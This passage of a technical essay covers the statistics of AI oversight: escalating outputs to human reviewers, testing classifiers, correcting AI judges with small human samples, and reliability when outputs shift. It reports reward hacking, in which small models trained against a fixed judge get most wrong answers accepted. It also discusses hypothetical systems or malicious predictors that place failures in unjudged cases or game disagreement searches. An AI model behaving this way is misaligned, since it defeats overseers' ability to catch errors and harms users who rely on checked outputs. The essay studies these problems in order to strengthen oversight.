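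| Tolerated error | Sent to a person | Error over all texts | Error where the AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.2% | 1.02% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 27.1% | 2.64% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% | 3.71% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 13.7% | 6.03% | 7.0% |

At an error tolerance of 5%, CARE used about 1,500 human labels. A method that calibrates a cut-off but never corrects the judge needed labels for 54% of the texts, or about 3,800. The share of texts that needed a human label also fell as CARE learned, from 41.4% of the first 500 to 16.8% of the last 500. Across the eight detectors, CARE used human labels for about 16% to 30% of the texts, and the average error ranged from 3.7% to 5.3%, so the highest was slightly above the tolerance.

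CARE's guarantee covers all decisions, including those made by people, which count as correct. Jung and colleagues' guarantee is stricter because it covers only the outputs the AI decides. In a test on instructions to robots, CARE's overall error was 4.76%, but it escalated 50.8% of the cases to people, so the AI was wrong on almost 10% of the cases it decided alone.

Both guarantees also concern averages, so a judge can meet them while doing well on common colds and badly on children's doses. In a driving test, CARE's final error stayed between 3.0% and 4.5% in each of six kinds of scene, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues also used approximations, and they used the same rule to choose informative outputs and to escalate risky ones. They therefore tested a close variant of the method their theorems cover.

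### When the person is wrong too

The "people" in CARE's experiments were stored reference labels, or a more exact simulator in the driving test, so they were correct by definition. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they err on a share h of escalated texts, the total error at a tolerance of 5% becomes

3.71% + 21.5% · h.

At h = 13%, the average error rate estimated earlier for physicians, the total is 6.5%. At h = 26%, the estimate for lower-quality answers, it is 9.3%. To keep the total under 5%, reviewers could be wrong on at most 6% of the cases they receive.

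People will probably do worse on escalated outputs than on random ones. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of the votes went to the more popular answer when the AI judges had decided the pair, and 81.5% when they hadn't. A single vote therefore went against the majority almost twice as often on the undecided pairs.

If reviewers of hate speech erred independently on 18.5% of escalated texts, a majority of three would be wrong on 9.0% and a majority of five on 4.7%. Five votes on each of the roughly 1,500 escalated texts would take about 7,600 labels, more than having one person label every text in the experiment once. Those single labels would contain more mistakes, but much of the saving in human labels still depends on assuming that one human answer per escalated text is enough.

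A wrong label can also affect decisions about other outputs. Suppose the physician mistakenly accepts an answer at (10, 10), far into the unacceptable region. The green band stretches to include it, and the learner accepts an answer at (5, 5) without querying the physician. The learner never queries answers inside a band, so it won't detect the mistake. In CARE, a wrong label shifts the verdicts on similar outputs and distorts the record of past mistakes used to set the cut-off. Jung and colleagues' guarantee still holds because it covers only agreement with people, whether or not they are right.

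Escalation is least useful when the AI judge and the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge and the physicians reviewing its work are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 10 answers and agree on 820. Now suppose a second judge is also wrong on 100 answers, but shares 80 of those mistakes with the physicians. It agrees with them on 960 answers, so a developer who picks judges by their agreement with raters would prefer it. But the physicians could correct only 20 of its mistakes, compared with 90 of the first judge's, however many answers it escalated.

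The available evidence gives some reason to expect such overlap but doesn't show how large it is. The pairs that divided people in Jung and colleagues' study were also harder for the AI judges, but people and judges can both find a case hard without giving the same wrong answer. Xia and colleagues report that language models inherit biases from their training data, and that their answers to psychological tasks often resemble those of people from Western, educated, industrialised societies. Raters from those societies might not notice a bias they share with the judge. Two models overlapped strongly on the geological documents, but one had been trained on the other's labels.

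Measuring how often people and an AI judge make the same errors requires outputs whose correct label comes from neither. A developer could take medical answers that can be checked against a dosing guideline, have both the judge and physicians label them without seeing the guideline, and count the answers that both mislabel. The physicians shouldn't see the judge's verdict either, because they might just confirm it, as the experts seem to have done in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*.

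## Testing the finished classifier, and what happens when the outputs change

Before relying on a classifier, a developer has to find out how often it is wrong, and this can take far more labels than training it. In the threshold example, binary search found the physician's cut-off with 12 labels, but testing that the finished rule errs on fewer than one answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels. The theorems give some guarantee without a test, but only if the labels are correct and the data separable, which the developer doesn't know.

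The figure of 30,000 comes from a short calculation. If the classifier errs on a share p of outputs, a random sample of n outputs contains none of its mistakes with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). A developer who finds no mistakes can reject every value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

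If a classifier makes no errors on a test of n labeled outputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with no errors on 300 labels puts the error rate below 1%, and one with no errors on 30,000 puts it below 0.01%. At three minutes per medical answer, physicians would need 1,500 hours to produce 30,000 labels.

A single mistake in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who expects to find one should plan for 47,000 labels. Fixing the mistake and repeating the test on the same outputs doesn't help, since the test will find no mistakes only because the developer used its labels to repair the classifier.

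The calculation also assumes correct labels. If physicians mislabel 0.5% of answers, a perfect classifier will seem to make 150 mistakes in 30,000. The developer can ask more physicians about the answers where the classifier and the first physician disagree, but this won't uncover answers on which both made the same mistake.

### Reusing the training labels

A developer who tests a classifier on its own training labels can measure an average error far from the true one if an active learner chose which outputs to label.

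Suppose a pool holds 100,000 answers. The classifier is wrong on 400 of the 2,000 borderline ones and 98 of the 98,000 ordinary ones, so its true error rate is about 0.5%. The learner requested labels for 1,000 borderline and 1,000 ordinary answers. If the classifier errs at the same rates on these, it gets about 201 of them wrong, so testing on them would give an error rate of about 10%.

The developer can correct this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in importance-weighted active learning. The learner picked half of the borderline answers, so each counts as two, and one in 98 of the ordinary answers, so each of those counts as 98. The weighted number of mistakes is 200 · 2 + 1 · 98 = 498, which is correct. But the estimate now depends heavily on one ordinary answer. If the sample had contained no ordinary mistakes, the estimate would have been 0.4%,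 and with two it would have been 0.6%.

In most active learning, an item's chance of selection changes as labels arrive. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), from Farquhar and colleagues. In experiments with image classifiers, *Active Testing* (2021) found that estimates without the correction clearly overstated the error.

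If a learner always picks the highest-scoring output to be labeled, weighting the labels can't correct the bias, because the other outputs had no chance of being picked. A developer who wants to reuse labels has to pick outputs partly at random and record each output's probability of being picked.

Weighting also doesn't remove a bias in the opposite direction. Training makes the classifier agree with its training labels, so it will look better on them than on new outputs. To measure the classifier's error fairly, the developer needs labels that weren't used in training.

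### Choosing what to test

A developer can make a test cheaper by concentrating it where mistakes are likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the outputs into groups, test a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the groups. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to

W · √(e(1 − e)),

where W is the group's share of all outputs and e is the classifier's error within it. In the example, this sends about a fifth of the test labels to the borderline answers, although they make up only 2% of the pool. With 2,000 labels, the standard error falls from 0.16 to 0.09 percentage points. A plain random sample would need about 6,500 labels to be as precise.

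Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection. Ideally, this chance would be proportional to the loss, so the developer would draw only from the 498 mistakes. Each mistake would have a 1 in 498 chance of selection, and its weighted result would be 498/100,000, so a single label would give the exact error rate. *Active Testing* confirmed this in an experiment that looked up the true answers beforehand. In practice, the developer has to predict where the mistakes are, usually with a second model.

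The best answers to label for training can be poor choices for testing. If physicians split 52 to 48 on a dose, BALD skips the answer because another label would teach the classifier nothing. But the classifier still contradicts about half the physicians, which counts towards its error. *Active Testing* found that choosing by the original model's plain uncertainty gave better estimates than choosing by mutual information, which BALD uses.

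These methods are much less useful for ruling out rare mistakes that the classifier makes with confidence. Unless the developer has some other clue to where those mistakes are, they have to label a random sample of the ordinary answers. These answers make up 98% of the pool, so showing that mistakes among them affect fewer than 0.01% of all outputs still takes about 29,400 labels, with no mistakes found.

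### Correcting an AI judge with a small human sample

An AI judge can label every output, but its average may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human sample to correct it. Let f(x) be the judge's verdict on output x, with 1 for "unacceptable" and 0 for "acceptable", and let y be a person's label. With N outputs that only the judge has seen and n random ones that a person has labelled too, the estimated share of unacceptable outputs is

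θ̂ = (average of f over the N outputs) + (average of y − f over the n labelled outputs).

Suppose the judge flags 13,500 of 100,000 medical answers, or 13.5%. Physicians label another 500 answers and reject 48, or 9.6%. The judge flags 65 of the same 500, or 13.0%, so it overstates the rate by 3.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 13.5% gives a corrected estimate of 10.1%.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however poor the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with the physicians. When the judge labels far more answers than the physicians do, the variance is about Var(y − f)/n, where y is the physicians' label, f is the judge's and n is the number of answers the physicians labeled. With physicians' labels alone, it is Var(y)/n. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this variance for judges that answer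 yes or no. Suppose 10% of answers are unacceptable, and the judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. With 500 physician labels, the standard error is then 1.04 percentage points, compared with 1.34 without the judge. Reaching the same precision with physicians' labels alone would take about 830 labels.

The judge can also make the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the judge a weight λ:

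θ̂ = (average of y over the n) + λ · [(average of f over the N) − (average of f over the n)].

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The developer estimates the best λ from the data. In the example, the best λ is about 0.65, which makes the 500 labels worth about 1,120.

The method may barely reduce the number of human labels needed to test a good filter. Suppose only 0.1% of the answers that pass the filter are unacceptable, and the judge has the same error rates as before. It will flag about 55 acceptable answers for every unacceptable one it catches. These false alarms add so much noise to the correction that the original method would need about 48 times as many human labels as a test without the judge. With the best λ, about 0.02, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 1.5%.

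The outputs that humans label must be a random sample of those the judge labelled. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge's predictions must not depend on the labels used to correct them. A judge trained on those 500 labels would look more accurate than it is, and the correction would be too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very small samples the method can do worse than human labels alone, and its software requires at least 15 human labels. A sample of 15 will usually contain no rare failures.

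A developer may want to use human labels both to improve the judge and to correct it. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) uses each label for only one of these purposes and studies how best to divide them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every label for both. It divides the labels into parts, trains several models, each on all but one part, and uses the omitted part to correct that model. Zrnic and Candès report consistently more precise results than from setting some labels aside for training.

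Most of this work assumes that the developer fixed the sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines the judge's verdicts with LURE so the developer can choose outputs during the test. Since the judge already accounts for the mistakes it can predict, the method selects outputs where the judge is likely to be wrong. Its confidence intervals are valid for large samples, but this is less reassuring when the sample contains only one or two mistakes.

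### When the outputs change

All these bounds describe the outputs the developer sampled. Suppose a classifier correctly passes 90% of a chatbot's answers and correctly blocks 9%. The remaining 1% give a wrong dose and cite a real guideline for it, and the classifier wrongly passes them with its highest scores. A test on 30,000 random answers would measure this 1% error rate accurately.

Now the developer has the chatbot write several answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is of the bad kind is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. With 100 candidates it is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. The same classifier still has an error of 1% on the original answers, but with 500 candidates nearly every user gets a wrong dose. Training the chatbot to score well can have the same effect.

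A guarantee for the old outputs still applies to the new ones, but in a weaker form. If no output becomes more than w times as common as before, a false-pass rate of ε can rise to at most wε. Choosing the best of N candidates makes no output more than N times as common. To keep false passes below 1% with 100 candidates, the developer needs a rate below 0.01% on the original answers. Showing this takes 30,000 clean labels. Training has no such limit. It can make a chatbot regularly use a phrase it almost never used before, so w can be in the millions, which makes the guarantee worthless.

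### Training against a fixed judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to write solutions that an AI judge would mark correct. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and did not change during the experiment. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and judge.

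| Model | Judge | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Accepted answers, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

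Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points at any stage in any combination, while the judges accepted more and more solutions. The mistakes they accepted could look ordinary, as in one solution where every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its lack of progress. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even then, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge. Its fall from 33% to 2% under the weakest judge is harder to explain without the judge.

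Across the twelve combinations, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end. But even the best judge in the table came to accept about half of all wrong answers, two to three times the share it would have accepted in a test before training. The exact figures may not carry over to a large chatbot, because the models were small and Wang used no penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often add to limit this problem.

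More labels make the judge more accurate, but they buy safety from this kind of training slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider an evaluator trained on M comparisons. They use the KL divergence K to measure how far the chatbot has moved from its original outputs. For the best of N candidates, K is usually taken as ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 for 100 candidates. In their model, the true quality of the answers can rise by at most

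σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among the original answers and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further training can't raise this ceiling and may lower the true quality. If 2pM grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the ceiling rises from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore allow 41% more improvement.

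Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The best true reward they could reach followed the square root of log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well in several settings. The theorem assumes that nobody used information about the answers' quality to choose the comparisons, so it doesn't show how much active learning could help.

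### Collecting fresh labels

If the outputs keep changing, the developer can keep labelling new ones. Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting preference labels. In the simplest, the original model wrote all the answers. In the second, they retrained the models from scratch after every 25,600 labels and collected the next labels on the new model's answers. In the other two, they updated the models after every 64 labels. For one of these, they collected labels on random pairs of answers. For the other, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and they collected a label on the pair that 100 small networks disagreed about most.

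All three methods that used fresh answers did much better than the one that didn't, and choosing which pairs to label gave the best results. But a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the preference labels and also scored the finished models, so a model that had learned to exploit this simulated rater's errors would have scored higher too. The experiment is good evidence that fresh labels help a model score well with the rater that supplied them, but weaker evidence that people would like its answers.

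The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which retraining the evaluator on new human feedback slowed the decline in true quality, though each retraining helped less than the last. A developer also needs fresh labels for testing. Showing an error rate below 0.1% after each of ten updates takes another 30,000 labels, even if no test finds an error.

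### Asking whenever the candidates disagree

Some guarantees don't assume that outputs come from a fixed source. In KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", outputs can arrive in any order, even one that an opponent picks. For each output, the learner must either give a good prediction or decline to predict and receive the label. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a learner with 100 predictors, one of which is good. If the predictors that have done well so far agree, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise, it gets a label from a person and penalises the predictors that were wrong.

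Selective sampling asks for a label only when the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. If the labels are correct and one of 100 candidates is perfect, each label eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner asks for at most 99 labels and never makes a mistake, however much the chatbot changes. But it can need many more labels when the source of outputs isn't fixed. Binary search can pick one of 100 thresholds with seven labels, while an opponent who presents the answers in order of risk can force the learner to ask for all 99. A chatbot whose answers slowly became riskier could have the same effect.

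The hull rule for escalation also requests a human label whenever it can't guarantee the right answer. But according to *Reliable prediction*, it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything richer than a small set of predictors or a class of linear ones. As in selective sampling, a neural network that can fit any labels would need a human label for every output.

Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* sets out an open problem. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, a person can check only one, and the day goes badly if any answer is unacceptable. On a bad day, the system's predictions are in total at least one bit worse than a good predictor's, where bits measure how surprising the person's answers are to the predictor. Over all the questions the person ever checks, the system falls at most ten bits behind the good predictor. Checking a random question reveals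 on average only 1/100,000 of a bad day's shortfall, so there could be 10 · 100,000, or a million, bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

If the system kept an explicit list of hypotheses, at least one in 1,000 of them good, the person could check the most disputed question each day and have at most 1,000 bad days. But a neural network has no such list. Asking the network to find questions it would answer badly doesn't solve this problem, because the developer can't tell whether a poor prediction reflects a fault or a question that even a good predictor would find hard.

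The wrong hypothesis may also be hard to catch. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes one that agrees with the right hypothesis except in a few strategically chosen situations. A single label from one of those situations would rule it out, so the difficulty is getting that label before the mistake does harm.

Searching for disagreements can be risky. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a malicious predictor that disagrees on a strange question to get that question shown to a person. It proposes asking the person only about questions that come up naturally, and using their answer as the output. A bad predictor can still wait for a suitable question, but it can't invent one. Because the system may then have to stop and wait for a person at a bad moment, the paper also suggests a limited search for disagreements on questions likely to come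 up soon.

All these schemes need at least one good candidate classifier and a person who gives good answers. If every remaining classifier accepts the outdated dose, they all agree, so nobody asks a person about it.

### Where the remaining errors fall

UK AISI asks whether an oversight method can decline to judge unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret, and says it knows of no earlier work on this. Regret is the total amount by which a system's results fall short of the best it could have achieved. The proposal includes selective versions of existing methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Selective oversight would suit a developer who can check only a few outputs, or who fears that some outputs could manipulate the overseer. But an unjudged output provides no feedback. If the overseer declines to judge 1% of answers, a system could do perfectly on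 the other 99% and put all its failures in that 1%.

Even a guarantee that covers every output may offer little protection. UK AISI says that training on fresh outputs bounds only the average regret, so single errors remain possible. It also says that average-case arguments give weak assurance if an attacker can force a system into rare, unsafe states. Assurance is also weak if the system itself can influence where its errors fall.

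Suppose a classifier errs on 1,000 of a million answers, or 0.1%, and a mistake would be fatal on only 100 of the million. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of fatal mistakes is 0.1. If the chatbot can choose where they fall, the classifier could err on all 100 of those answers with the same average error rate. To rule out even one fatal mistake by measuring the average, the developer would need to show that the error rate is below one in a million, which takes three million clean labels.

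UK AISI asks whether developers could instead limit what a system can do where it errs, or check its actions before it carries them out. In this example, physicians could check all 100 dangerous answers in five hours if the developer can recognise them by a feature the chatbot can't disguise.
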